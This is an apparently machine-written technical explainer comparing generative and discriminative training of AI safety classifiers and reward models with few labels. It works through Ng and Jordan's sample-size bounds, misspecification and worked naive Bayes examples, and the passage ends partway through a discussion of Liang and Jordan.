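# Generative and discriminative training of safety classifiers and reward models from few labels

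## Classifiers, reward models and the two ways to train them

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as harmful or acceptable. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, in which people attach the correct class (the label) to some example inputs and an algorithm fits the function to those examples. A generative classifier models how inputs and labels occur together and uses that to infer the label. A discriminative classifier models only the label given the input, not how common each input is. Ng and Jordan showed in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001) that generative classifiers can do better when labels are few, while discriminative classifiers tend to do better when labels are plentiful.

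Developers of language models can sample outputs almost for free, but they often have few labels because human judgements cost money. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a single human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Lambert also reports that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks.

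Safety data can also go out of date when guidelines or users' habits change, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. In one of their experiments at OpenAI, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Fixing such problems often means labelling the data again.

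### Five hundred labels and half a million outputs

Suppose a developer has m = 500 outputs with human labels and u = 500,000 without, so the labelled share λ = m/(m+u) is about 0.1%. Having about 500 labels is realistic, since Mu and colleagues labelled 518 completions by hand to tune the prompts of an automated grader. If a safety label costs about what Lambert quotes for a preference label, the 500 labels cost between $500 and $5,000, and labelling the rest would cost between $500,000 and $5 million.

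Another AI model could label the pool for less than $5,000, at Lambert's figure of under $0.01 per AI judgement. Alibaba's Qwen team did something similar for its safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), several Qwen models voted on the labels, with a small hand-labelled set as the reference. The votes on severity reached an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are truly harmful with the share of harmful items that get flagged; 1 is perfect.) AI labelling is therefore a cheap alternative to any method that exploits the unlabelled pool. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI preference labels have low noise and high bias. A judge model that misreads one kind of output will tend to do so throughout the pool, and the 500 human labels may be the only way to notice.

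### What safety classifiers and reward models do

A safety classifier takes an AI output, normally with the prompt that led to it, and returns a verdict. Qwen3Guard returns one of three levels (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. For responses, it also reports whether the assistant refused. Two labels, harmful and acceptable, are enough for most of the theory. The classifier needs to see the output because malicious prompts often get safe responses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models, and at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Classifiers trained on labels for the whole interaction reached an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.885 when they had the response, and between 0.05 and 0.51 when they had only the prompt.

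A reward model returns a score instead of a class. Annotators compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, which, as Lambert notes, need not be good. Developers then train the reward model to give the chosen output the higher score, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen. Each choice is a label with two possible values, so training a reward model is a classification problem whose inputs are pairs of outputs. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so mistakes in the reward model can affect the language model's behaviour.

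### Modelling the output, or only the label

Write x for whatever the classifier takes in (here an AI output and its prompt) and y for the label. A generative classifier estimates how common each label is, p(y), and what outputs with that label look like, p(x | y). Together these give the joint distribution p(x, y), and Bayes' rule gives the label:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x | y) p(y) over all labels.

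A discriminative classifier goes straight to the left-hand side. It posits some function f with adjustable parameters θ,

p(y | x) = f(x, y; θ),

and the developer picks the θ that makes the observed labels most probable, or the one that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

The joint and discriminative objectives differ by the term log p(x), since log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x). A joint fit therefore has to account for the outputs as well as the labels. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik, whom Ng and Jordan quote, thought it a mistake to solve the more general problem on the way to the one you care about. But the extra term lets a joint fit use the 500,000 unlabelled outputs, which a purely discriminative fit can't use, because an output without a label is still evidence about p(x).

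In an example with invented counts, each output has three yes/no features, and 30 of the 500 labelled outputs are harmful.

| Feature | Among 30 harmful outputs | Among 470 acceptable outputs | Naive Bayes weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives step-by-step instructions | 24 (80%) | 94 (20%) | +2.77 |
| Names a dangerous substance | 18 (60%) | 47 (10%) | +2.60 |
| Contains a refusal | 3 (10%) | 235 (50%) | −2.20 |

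A full model of p(x | y) would need a probability for each of the eight combinations of features in each class, and n features have 2ⁿ combinations. *Naive Bayes* avoids this by assuming that the features are independent within each class. It then needs only the shares in the table and the overall rate of harmful outputs, 6%. For an output with instructions, a dangerous substance and no refusal, the product is 0.06 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0259 for the harmful class and 0.94 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0094 for the acceptable class. The probability of harm is therefore 0.0259 / (0.0259 + 0.0094), or 73%.

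A weighted sum gives the same answer. If a feature appears in a share a of harmful outputs and a share b of acceptable ones, its weight is log[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))]. MIT's lecture notes *Discriminative vs Generative Classification* derive this formula. The sum s is the total of the weights of the features that are present, plus a constant (−4.36 here), and the function 1/(1 + e^−s) turns s into a probability.

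*Logistic regression* uses the same weighted sum, with three weights and a constant, but fits all four numbers together so that the predicted probabilities match the 500 labels as closely as possible. It doesn't estimate how often harmful outputs contain instructions. Ng and Jordan call two classifiers like these a generative-discriminative pair, because they have the same form of decision rule but different fitting criteria. Comparing their errors therefore shows the effect of the training alone.

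*Linear discriminant analysis* is the generative method for continuous features, such as the fraction of an output's sentences that give instructions. It models each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points around its own average and assumes the clouds all have the same spread and tilt. The boundary between the classes is then a flat plane, and logistic regression is again the discriminative partner. Because the clouds can be tilted, the method can account for two features that rise and fall together, which naive Bayes cannot do.

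### Approximation error and estimation error

A model is *misspecified* when it cannot represent the true distribution. Naive Bayes is misspecified whenever features are correlated within a class, as they nearly always are in real text. For example, a recipe for a poison both gives steps and names substances.

As an extreme case, suppose the second feature in the table is an exact copy of the first, so its shares are also 80% and 20%, and refusals stay independent of both. An output with instructions and no refusal then has a 31% chance of being harmful. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, estimates 65%, and flags the output. More labels don't help, because every share it uses is already right. Logistic regression can split one weight between the two copies, so with enough labels it estimates 31%.

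To separate this kind of error from the kind that more labels do cure, let E(m) be a method's error rate after training on m labels, E(∞) the rate it would settle at with unlimited labels, and E₀ the lowest rate that any rule could reach. Then

E(m) − E₀ = [E(∞) − E₀] + [E(m) − E(∞)].

The left-hand side is the total excess error. The first bracket is the *approximation error* and the second is the *estimation error*. In the example with the copied feature, naive Bayes settles at an error rate of 11.1% while the best possible rule gets 6.0%, so its approximation error is 5.1 percentage points. (The best rule there simply calls everything acceptable, which shows why safety researchers prefer measures such as F1 to the plain error rate when harm is rare.)

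Textbook definitions of approximation and estimation error differ slightly. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) gives the classical definition, which separates the two at the best model in the family rather than at the model the method converges to. These are the same for a method that directly minimises the error it is judged on, but they may differ for a joint fit with a wrong model. In the example, the better rule is also a weighted sum, but naive Bayes does not converge to it. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) describes approximation error as the error of a predictor trained on infinite data, which suits joint fits better. Some authors call this quantity asymptotic bias, which is a little unfortunate because Brown and Ali's main point is that the split into approximation and estimation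 error differs from the split into bias and variance. Estimation error contributes to both bias and variance.

A model can have less of one error and more of the other. Dubois and colleagues trained linear classifiers on top of 169 pretrained image models. With all the labels in the ImageNet dataset, the classifier on a SwAV network was 76% accurate, compared with 74% for an MSN network. With three labels per class, SwAV's accuracy was 37% and MSN's was 63%. The comparison doesn't include a generative classifier, but it is a good reason to distrust any ranking of methods that doesn't state the number of labels.

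### Two senses of "generative"

People who work on reward models use "discriminative" and "generative" in a different sense. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *RRC* (2026) call a reward model discriminative if it outputs a number directly and generative if it produces its judgement as text. By the definitions above, both kinds are normally discriminative.

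A language model that writes out a verdict on a text is discriminative in the older sense, even if it is called generative, because it models p(y | x), the probability of the label given the text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to answer whether a solution to a problem is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes", given the problem and the solution, as the score. *Reward Auditor* (2025) similarly defines the reward for a comparison as the log-probability of the verdict given the entire input. *Generative Verifiers* also samples 32 written rationales and averages the probability of "Yes" over them, but the average still estimates the probability of the label given the problem and the solution. The "generative" version of Qwen3Guard is also discriminative in this sense, since it writes out a verdict on text that it takes as given. A generative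 classifier in the older sense would estimate how probable the output is if it is harmful and how probable it is if it is acceptable, then combine the two estimates by Bayes' rule.

By default, Zhang and colleagues also train their verifier to write correct solutions, which amounts to fitting part of p(x | y), for the "correct" label only. This makes the training objective a hybrid of generative and discriminative training, but the resulting classifier works discriminatively because its score at test time still comes from the probability of "Yes".

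In one study, using a verifier to choose among candidate solutions raised the share of grade-school maths problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. A survey reports that generative reward models generalise better to unfamiliar data. Both results concern models that give their verdicts as text, often with written reasoning, so they don't show whether a developer should model the distribution of outputs.

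### The question in testable form

Modelling the outputs as well as the labels may lower the error for a given number of labels, m. A fair test of this fixes the labels, the features and the test set, changes only the training method, and repeats the comparison at several values of m. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea, 2025) uses most of this design. It trains on 200 or 2,000 labelled examples plus the rest of the dataset with its labels hidden, and averages the results over three random draws. All its methods are discriminative, so the test would also need a joint model.

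They also drew harmful and harmless examples in equal numbers, which a developer cannot do before labelling any. In the seven-model corpus, at most 7% of responses were unsafe, even when the prompts looked malicious. At that rate, 500 outputs drawn at random would contain about 35 harmful ones at most. A generative classifier would have to learn what harmful outputs look like from those examples and whatever it can extract from the pool.

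There are two comparisons to run. One gives both methods only the 500 labels, which isolates the effect of the joint fit. The other adds the 500,000 unlabelled outputs, and it should compare the generative method with a discriminative classifier that also uses them, perhaps with machine-made labels. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) restates the usual expectation for the first comparison, that naive Bayes beats logistic regression only when samples are small. Whether 500 is small depends on the number of features, n, and on how fast each method's estimation error shrinks as the number of labels, m, grows.

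## The Ng and Jordan result on sample size

Ng and Jordan worked out how many labelled examples naive Bayes and logistic regression each need to get close to the error rate they would have with unlimited labels. Under some conditions, naive Bayes needs a number proportional to log n, where n is the number of features. Their bound for logistic regression is proportional to n. Going from 64 features to 4,096 doubles log n but multiplies n by 64.

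The result contradicts what Ng and Jordan call folk wisdom, that the number of examples a model needs is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Naive Bayes has more parameters than logistic regression. With n yes/no features and two classes, naive Bayes estimates 2n feature probabilities and one class probability, while logistic regression fits n weights and a constant.

### Where logistic regression settles, and how fast

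In Proposition 1, Ng and Jordan prove that with unlimited labels the discriminative classifier makes no more errors than its generative counterpart. Both methods produce linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum to a cut-off. The proof assumes that the discriminative method picks the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training labels. With unlimited labels, that classifier also has the lowest true error of any linear classifier. Naive Bayes, the generative method, converges to a linear classifier too, so its error can't be lower.

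Proposition 2 limits how far the discriminative classifier can be from that limit after m labels. The gap is at most of the order of

√((n/m) · log(m/n)).

A classifier chosen for its low training error may have a higher true error. Vapnik's theory of uniform convergence limits how often this happens. If a family of classifiers isn't too flexible and there are enough examples, the training error of every classifier in the family is close to its true error at the same time. The VC dimension measures flexibility as the largest number of points that the family can split into two classes in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it grows linearly with the number of features, n. The error bound depends only on the ratio m/n, where m is the number of labeled examples, so doubling the number of features requires twice as many labels for the same guarantee.

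The formula leaves a constant factor unspecified. If the constant were 1, the bound for 64 features and 500 labels would be 0.51, which is no better than guessing, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 41,000 labels. Logistic regression usually does much better than this in practice. The proposition is useful for showing how the bound grows with n.

### Why log n examples are enough to estimate the shares

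Naive Bayes estimates each share from a separate count, so the proof of Lemma 3 can treat the shares one at a time. The lemma shows that, with on the order of (1/ε²) · log(n/δ) examples, all the estimates are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ.

Hoeffding's inequality gives usable numbers. If a class has k labelled examples, the probability that one estimated share is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²k). There are 2n shares, and the chance that at least one of them is off can't exceed the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), which is 4n·exp(−2ε²k). Setting this equal to δ and solving for k gives

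k = ln(4n/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the denominator is 0.02. With 64 features, k is about 427 examples per class, and with 4,096 features it is about 635. The logarithm appears because each extra example shrinks the chance of failure by a constant factor, while the chance of failure grows only in proportion to the number of features. Doubling the number of features requires about 35 more examples per class. Halving ε to 0.05 has a much larger effect, quadrupling the number of examples required.

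The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and typical errors are smaller. With only 30 harmful examples and 64 features, it guarantees only that every estimated share is within 38 percentage points of the true share. The estimate for a feature that appears in half of harmful outputs would typically be off by about 9 points. The bound is larger because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover unlucky samples and the union bound has to cover the worst of 128 estimates.

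### From accurate shares to accurate verdicts

Naive Bayes can estimate each share accurately and still classify outputs poorly. It adds n + 1 terms, one for each feature and one for the class rates, and flags the output if the total is positive. Small errors in thousands of terms could add up to a large error in the total.

The terms are also logarithms, so an error of a given size changes a term more when the share is small. Estimating a 20% share as 10% changes its logarithm by 0.69, while estimating an 80% share as 70% changes it by 0.13. Theorem 4 therefore assumes that every feature's share in each class is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, for some fixed ρ₀ above zero. For continuous features, it assumes that the variance is at least ρ₀. Each term is then off by at most τ, which is of order √(log n / m), and the total is off by at most about τn.

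l∞(x) is the total that naive Bayes would compute with the true shares. An error of τn can change the verdict only if l∞(x) is within τn of zero. In the example with three features, an output with instructions, a dangerous substance and no refusal scores −4.36 + 2.77 + 2.60 = 1.01. Errors of 0.3 in each of the four terms could add up to 1.2 and flip the verdict. An output with none of the three features scores −4.36, so a total error of 1.2 wouldn't change its verdict.

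Ng and Jordan define G(τ) as the probability that an output is on the correct side of zero but within τn of it. They leave out outputs on the wrong side because flipping those verdicts would only reduce the error. Theorem 4 is then

E(m) ≤ E(∞) + G(τ), with τ of order √(log n / m).

The margin τn grows with the number of features, n, so the theorem is useful only if the scores grow too. Proposition 5 shows that they do if the shares in the two classes differ by at least γ in some fixed fraction of the features. The average score is then above zero for harmful outputs and below zero for acceptable ones, in both cases by an amount proportional to n. This follows because a feature's average contribution among harmful outputs is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, which is never negative. By a standard inequality, it is at least 2γ² for each feature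 whose shares differ by γ or more. If half of 64 features differ by γ = 0.2, they contribute at least 32 × 0.08 = 2.6 on average, and half of 4,096 features contribute at least 164.

Even if the average score is high, many individual scores could still be near zero. If the features are independent within each class, their fluctuations mostly cancel, and G(τ) becomes exponentially small as n grows, as long as τ is smaller than the average score per feature. If the features are correlated, Ng and Jordan use Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a looser bound that in the worst case doesn't improve with n. With continuous features, it is enough for the density of scores near zero to be at most of order 1/n. G(τ) is then at most proportional to τ, so quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound on the estimation error.

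Corollary 6 combines these steps. Suppose a developer accepts an estimation error of ε₀, and G(τ) is at most ε₀/2 plus some quantity that vanishes as τ goes to zero, whatever the value of n. The developer then needs τ to be small enough to bring that quantity below ε₀/2. Since τ depends only on the ratio log n / m, a number of labels proportional to log n is enough.

None of this bounds E(∞) itself. Naive Bayes can converge quickly to a bad rule, for example when one feature is a copy of another.

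### The assumptions applied to harmful outputs

The log n result treats the rate of the rarer class as a constant, but for safety classifiers that constant can matter more than n. Lemma 3 requires several hundred examples of each class. Acceptable outputs are easy to find, but a developer who labels outputs at random must label many to find enough harmful ones.

| Features | Harmful examples for ε = 0.1 | Random labels if 6% are harmful | Random labels if 1% are harmful |
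|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 274 | 4,570 | 27,400 |
| 64 | 427 | 7,120 | 42,700 |
| 4,096 | 635 | 10,600 | 63,500 |

At $1 to $10 per label, the labels for the last entry would cost between $63,500 and $635,000. Increasing the number of features from 64 to 4,096 raises the cost by half, and reducing the share of harmful examples from 6% to 1% multiplies it by six.

If 1% of outputs are harmful, 500 random labels will include about five harmful examples. Logistic regression would have the same few examples to learn from, so rarity isn't a reason to prefer it. A classifier that flags nothing is wrong only 1% of the time, so a guarantee of being within 10 percentage points of the limit doesn't show that the classifier catches any harmful outputs.

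A developer can avoid much of the labelling by choosing which outputs to label, for instance those that a weak classifier flags. If half of the chosen outputs are harmful, finding 635 harmful examples takes about 1,270 labels. But choosing outputs this way can distort a joint model. Suppose the developer labels only outputs that give instructions or name a dangerous substance. Any labelled output without instructions must then name a substance, so the two features are dependent within each class even if they were independent in the full pool. Naive Bayes will get their weights wrong. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem if its own model is right, because the choice depends only on x and so leaves p(y | x) unchanged. One remedy is to choose outputs at random with unequal probabilities, then weight each labelled output by one over its probability of being chosen. This works only if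 every output has some chance of being chosen.

Proposition 5 requires a fixed fraction of the features to differ between the classes. Whether they do depends on how the developer builds the features. The condition is plausible for 64 yes/no questions that someone wrote with harm in mind, but much less so for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, most of which have nothing to do with harm and are also rare enough to break the assumption about ρ₀. Each irrelevant feature adds sampling error to the score without adding any signal. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how this affects sample size. In its version of the proof, the number of examples that naive Bayes needs grows with 1/ρ₀² and with 1/β², where β measures how much the features distinguish the classes on average, so halving β would quadruple the number of examples needed.

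The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent draws. Developers often sample many outputs from the same prompt, and 500 outputs from 50 prompts probably contain less information than 500 outputs from 500 prompts.

### The experiments on fifteen datasets

Ng and Jordan tested their prediction on 15 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning problems. Eight had continuous features and seven had discrete ones. The tasks included telling handwritten 2s from 3s and predicting whether a house price was above the median. For each training-set size, they split the data at random 1,000 times and averaged the error on the held-out examples. The training sets had at most a few hundred examples, about as many as the developer's 500 labels.

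Ng and Jordan found that naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and that logistic regression caught up and often overtook it as the training set grew. In a few cases, mostly on small datasets, logistic regression never caught up, and they suggest that there weren't enough examples for it to do so.

One detail of the set-up favoured naive Bayes. When a straight boundary could separate the training classes perfectly, logistic regression had many possible solutions, and the experiment picked one at random. Practitioners would normally add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to get a more sensible solution. Ng and Jordan left it out because, they argued, it changes the family of models. But their naive Bayes used Laplace smoothing, which adds one to the count of each feature value and is itself a mild form of regularisation.

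Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments on the same 15 datasets. On the eight continuous datasets, they compared logistic regression with two versions of linear discriminant analysis, one with a diagonal covariance matrix (which treats the features as independent within each class, like naive Bayes) and one with a full covariance matrix.

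| Generative classifier | Datasets | Datasets with two regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis, diagonal covariance | 8 continuous | 8 |
| Discriminant analysis, full covariance | 8 continuous | 6 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 discrete | 3 |

Xue and Titterington concluded that the two regimes "may not be so reliable". Their counts seem to support Ng and Jordan more than that suggests, at least for continuous features. Three of the four discrete datasets without two regimes have fewer than 150 usable examples, so the training sets may have been too small to show them. But the fourth has 277, and a dataset with 232 does show the pattern. They also report only training sets with more examples than predictor variables, because their implementation of logistic regression can't estimate all its weights otherwise. This excludes the range in which naive Bayes should have its biggest advantage. On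 the other hand, for some datasets they selected features using all the observations, including those they later tested on, which made the two regimes easier to see.

They checked the generative model's Gaussian assumption with a standard test, which rejected normality within the classes for 234 of the 235 features in the continuous datasets. The model still did better than the discriminative one with few labels.

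The two regimes appeared less reliably in Xue and Titterington's simulations, which used 16 datasets. When the data matched the assumptions of a version of discriminant analysis, that version did at least as well as logistic regression at every sample size, so there was no crossover. This is expected, since a correct model has no approximation error. When the data were log-normal, and so heavily skewed, logistic regression had the lower asymptotic error, but discriminant analysis showed no convincing advantage at small sample sizes. The simulations suggest that a crossover requires a generative model that is moderately wrong. They can't test how the number of labels needed grows with the number of features, because every dataset had two features.

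### How much comes from independence

Bradley Efron's 1975 paper *The Efficiency of Logistic Regression Compared to Normal Discriminant Analysis* had found a much smaller gap. As the number of examples m grows, the excess errors of both methods shrink in proportion to 1/m, but logistic regression is typically only between half and two-thirds as efficient. It therefore needs roughly 750 to 1,000 labels to match discriminant analysis with 500. Needing fewer labels would help a developer, but this gap is a constant factor, whereas the gap between n and log n grows with n.

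Ng and Jordan point out that Efron's assumptions differ from theirs in two ways. Efron used a full covariance matrix, which records how every pair of features varies together. It has 2,080 separate entries with 64 features and about 8.4 million with 4,096. Discriminant analysis needs the inverse of this matrix to compute its weights, and the estimated matrix has no inverse until the number of examples is at least of order n, so the method can't learn from log n examples. Efron also assumed that the classes are Gaussian, in which case both methods converge to the same rule and only their speed can differ.

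So most of the speed in the theorem comes from assuming independence, and much less from joint training. Xue and Titterington similarly suggest that naive Bayes may owe its efficiency to the bias of an overly simple model. In their experiments on real data, the diagonal version of discriminant analysis did better than the full version with few examples and worse with many. The full version still did better than logistic regression with few examples and about as well with many, roughly as Efron's result predicts.

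This limits what a developer can infer from the theorem about richer generative models. A model that can represent how instructions and dangerous substances occur together will have less approximation error than naive Bayes, but it loses some or all of the log n guarantee. Xue and Titterington therefore advise against generalising from naive Bayes to all generative classifiers. They think the choice between generative and discriminative classifiers should depend on how confident one is in the model of p(x, y) compared with the model of p(y | x).

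### Logistic regression as people actually fit it

Proposition 1 assumes that the discriminative method minimises the number of mistakes. Almost nobody trains logistic regression that way, because the computation is impractical with many features. The usual method minimises the logistic loss, the average of −log p(y | x), which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the labels. When the linear model is wrong, the two criteria can favour different boundaries, so logistic regression can converge to a higher error than its generative counterpart.

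This example uses invented counts for 200 outputs, which stand for the whole population. The only feature is the number of dangerous substances an output names.

| Substances named | Outputs | Harmful | True share harmful | Logistic regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 33 | 33% | 29% |
| 1 | 60 | 27 | 45% | 54% |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 97% |

Logistic regression fits a single slope. The 40 outputs that name four substances are all harmful, so maximising the likelihood gives a steep curve, which raises the estimated probability of harm for one substance above 50%. The classifier flags outputs with one substance and makes 33 + 33 = 66 mistakes, an error rate of 33%. Linear discriminant analysis uses only the class averages here, 1.87 substances for harmful outputs and 0.33 for acceptable ones. The classes are equally common, so the cut-off is halfway between the averages,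 at 1.1. This method flags only the outputs with four substances and makes 33 + 27 = 60 mistakes, an error rate of 30%, which is the best any linear rule can do on this data.

More labels won't help, since these results are already the limits as the number of labels grows. The discriminant model is also wrong, because the counts are nothing like two Gaussians, but here it happens to put the boundary in a better place. In other examples the likelihood fit does better. The proposition rules out the discriminant model doing better only when it is compared with a classifier that minimises mistakes directly.

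Zheng and colleagues repaired this part of the theory. They analysed logistic regression with the logistic loss and allowed any fixed number of classes, K, so their results also cover a classifier with levels such as safe, controversial and unsafe. Their proof for logistic regression first shows that with m examples the logistic loss is within about √(K³n/m) of the lowest that a linear model can reach. It then shows that if a classifier's logistic loss exceeds the minimum by some amount, its error rate exceeds the minimum by at most √2 times the square root of that amount, plus an allowance for the linear model being wrong.

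The number of examples needed is again proportional to n for logistic regression and to log n for naive Bayes. The proof for naive Bayes is similar to that of Theorem 4 but covers every pair of classes, since an error in the scores could swap any two of them. It also clarifies the requirement on correlated features. The variance of the score must grow more slowly than n², which allows a fair amount of correlation but rules out features that are all copies of one another.

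Even with unlimited labels, the theorem guarantees only that logistic regression's error rate will be within √(2ν) of the limit. Here ν is an upper bound on how much the logistic loss of the best linear model exceeds that of the best possible model. In the example with dangerous substances, ν is about 0.014, so √(2ν) is about 17 percentage points, while logistic regression is actually 3 points worse than the best linear rule. The guarantee is loose, but it shows that the loss of accuracy is limited when the linear model is nearly right.

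The guarantee also improves slowly. Even if ν is zero, it shrinks like the inverse fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Logistic regression does much better than this in practice, so the formula is not a reliable prediction for 500 labels. In simulations with five Gaussian classes, Zheng and colleagues did find the predicted growth, with logistic regression needing labels in proportion to n and naive Bayes in proportion to log n. Naive Bayes also converged faster on features from pretrained image models.

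### Many features, few of them useful

Prasad, Niculescu-Mizil and Ravikumar (2017), in *On Separability of Loss Functions, and Revisiting Discriminative Vs Generative Models*, extended the comparison to a broad class of distributions and to problems with many features. Their central idea is separability, roughly how close a training objective is to splitting into parts that one can optimise separately. The naive Bayes likelihood splits completely, into one part per feature. The logistic regression objective is much less separable, and less separable objectives need more examples to converge.

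The analysis covers both the largest error in any one parameter and the combined error across all of them. A generative classifier can have a low error in every parameter but a high combined error, because thousands of small errors add up. Setting small estimated differences between the classes to zero fixes this when most features are irrelevant. In the simulations, logistic regression did worse than a generative classifier with this correction, especially when more of the features mattered.

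Several reviewers for NIPS, the conference that published the work, questioned the central comparison. The submitted version stated that only the generative approach has a logarithmic dependence on the number of features, but one reviewer thought the dependence looked the same in both formulas. Another asked for softer wording because the paper had no lower bounds. The second objection also applies, to some extent, to Ng and Jordan, because an upper bound on how many examples logistic regression needs doesn't prove that it needs that many. They do cite a lower bound of order n, but it is for the worst possible distribution, and naive Bayes may not learn quickly on that distribution.

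Ng showed in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that the number of examples logistic regression needs can grow only logarithmically too, in this case with the number of irrelevant features, if it is trained with an L1 penalty. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set the weights of useless features to exactly zero. *Fast Classification Rates for High-dimensional Gaussian Generative Models* gives a matching result for Gaussian classes. If the best rule uses only s of the n features, the excess error of L1-penalised logistic regression is at most of order (s log n)/m. This bound is much better than those for the other methods in the comparison, including ordinary linear discriminant analysis.

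If 10 out of 4,096 features matter, s log n is about 83. If half of them matter, it is about 17,000, and the penalty saves nothing compared with a requirement proportional to n. The naive Bayes result in Proposition 5, by contrast, requires a fixed fraction of the features to be informative. A developer with 500 labels and thousands of features should therefore include an L1-penalised logistic regression in the comparison. If only a few features are informative, it may remove most of the advantage expected of naive Bayes under the 2001 theorem.

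## What a wrong model costs each method

The log n result describes how quickly naive Bayes approaches its limiting error, but not how high that error is. A developer with 500 labels therefore has to weigh naive Bayes's faster learning against the risk that its error may level off higher than a discriminative classifier's.

### Where each method ends up

Both methods maximise a likelihood, so one theorem covers them. According to Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, maximum likelihood with unlimited data converges to the member of the model closest to the true distribution, even when the true distribution lies outside the model. (The theorem needs a unique closest member and some technical conditions.) Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL. For a joint fit, the divergence of the model p_θ from the true distribution p* splits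 into two parts:

KL for (x, y) = KL for x + average over x of KL for (y | x).

The part for x measures how badly the model describes the outputs. The part for (y | x) is the excess log-loss, which is how far the average of −log p_θ(y | x) exceeds its lowest possible value. A discriminative fit minimises only the excess log-loss, so with unlimited labels it reaches the lowest log-loss that any model in the family can achieve. A joint fit minimises the sum, so it can end up predicting the label worse if that improves the description of the outputs enough. If the model is correct, one setting of θ brings both parts to zero, so there is no trade-off between them.

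*An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) credits Tom Minka with this way of comparing generative and discriminative training. If p(x) in the joint model has its own copy of the parameters, θ′, separate from the θ in p(y | x), then fitting θ is the same as discriminative training. Generative training is the special case where θ′ = θ. Without that constraint, the model has more freedom to fit the labels, but also to overfit them.

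The fit with the lowest log-loss doesn't always have the lowest error rate, as the example with counts of dangerous substances showed. Most of the theory below concerns log-loss, on which the discriminative fit does at least as well as the generative fit with unlimited training data.

### One cue counted five times

Suppose 1 output in 100 is harmful, and a cue appears in 60% of harmful outputs and 20% of acceptable ones. The cue is three times as likely in harmful outputs, so it raises the odds of harm from 1/99 to 3/99, a probability of 2.9%. Now suppose the developer's feature list contains the cue five times, as can easily happen when, for instance, five keyword rules all fire on the same phrase. The extra copies add no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by three for each of the five copies. This gives odds of 3⁵/99 = 243/99, a probability of 71%.

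| Copies of the cue | Naive Bayes estimate when the cue is present | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 21% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 45% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 71% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 2.9% |

Among 10,000 outputs, 2,040 contain the cue and 60 of those are harmful. With five copies of the cue and a 50% cut-off, naive Bayes flags all 2,040. In this example, it does much worse with the cue than it would without it. Its error rate is 20.2%, compared with 1% for a classifier that flags nothing. Its log-loss is 0.28, compared with 0.056 for always predicting 1% and 0.052 for the true probabilities.

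Logistic regression gives the five copies a total weight of log 6 = 1.79, which is the change in log-odds between an output without the cue and one with it. Naive Bayes gives each copy a weight of 1.79, for a total of 8.96.

Naive Bayes could represent the right answer. If its shares for the cue were 43.0% and 34.5% instead of 60% and 20%, the five copies together would multiply the odds by the correct factors, three when the cue is present and one half when it is absent. But the joint likelihood penalises those shares because they are wrong.

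*Markov Property in Generative Classifiers* (Varando, Bielza and colleagues, 2018) explains that, in general, when features have a fixed set of values, any given function from outputs to log-odds is compatible with many joint distributions, which differ in the probabilities they assign to the outputs, p(x). A joint model can therefore have a badly wrong p(x) and still have the correct p(y | x). In the example, however, maximising the joint likelihood leads to a model whose p(y | x) is wrong too.

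Words in real text partly repeat each other's information, and longer texts have more of this overlap. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* gives evidence that naive Bayes probabilities approach zero or one exponentially with document length. Some of this is justified, because longer documents usually contain more evidence, but the estimates become extreme too quickly because new words don't always add new information.

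### Liang and Jordan's analysis

Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, compare the methods when both use the same family of models. They split the total excess loss into approximation error and estimation error, as above but with log-loss in place of the error rate. Their analysis covers exponential families, a broad class that includes naive Bayes with yes/no features. Corollary 1 has two parts:

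- If the model is correct, both methods have zero approximation error, and the generative fit has the lower estimation error once m is large.
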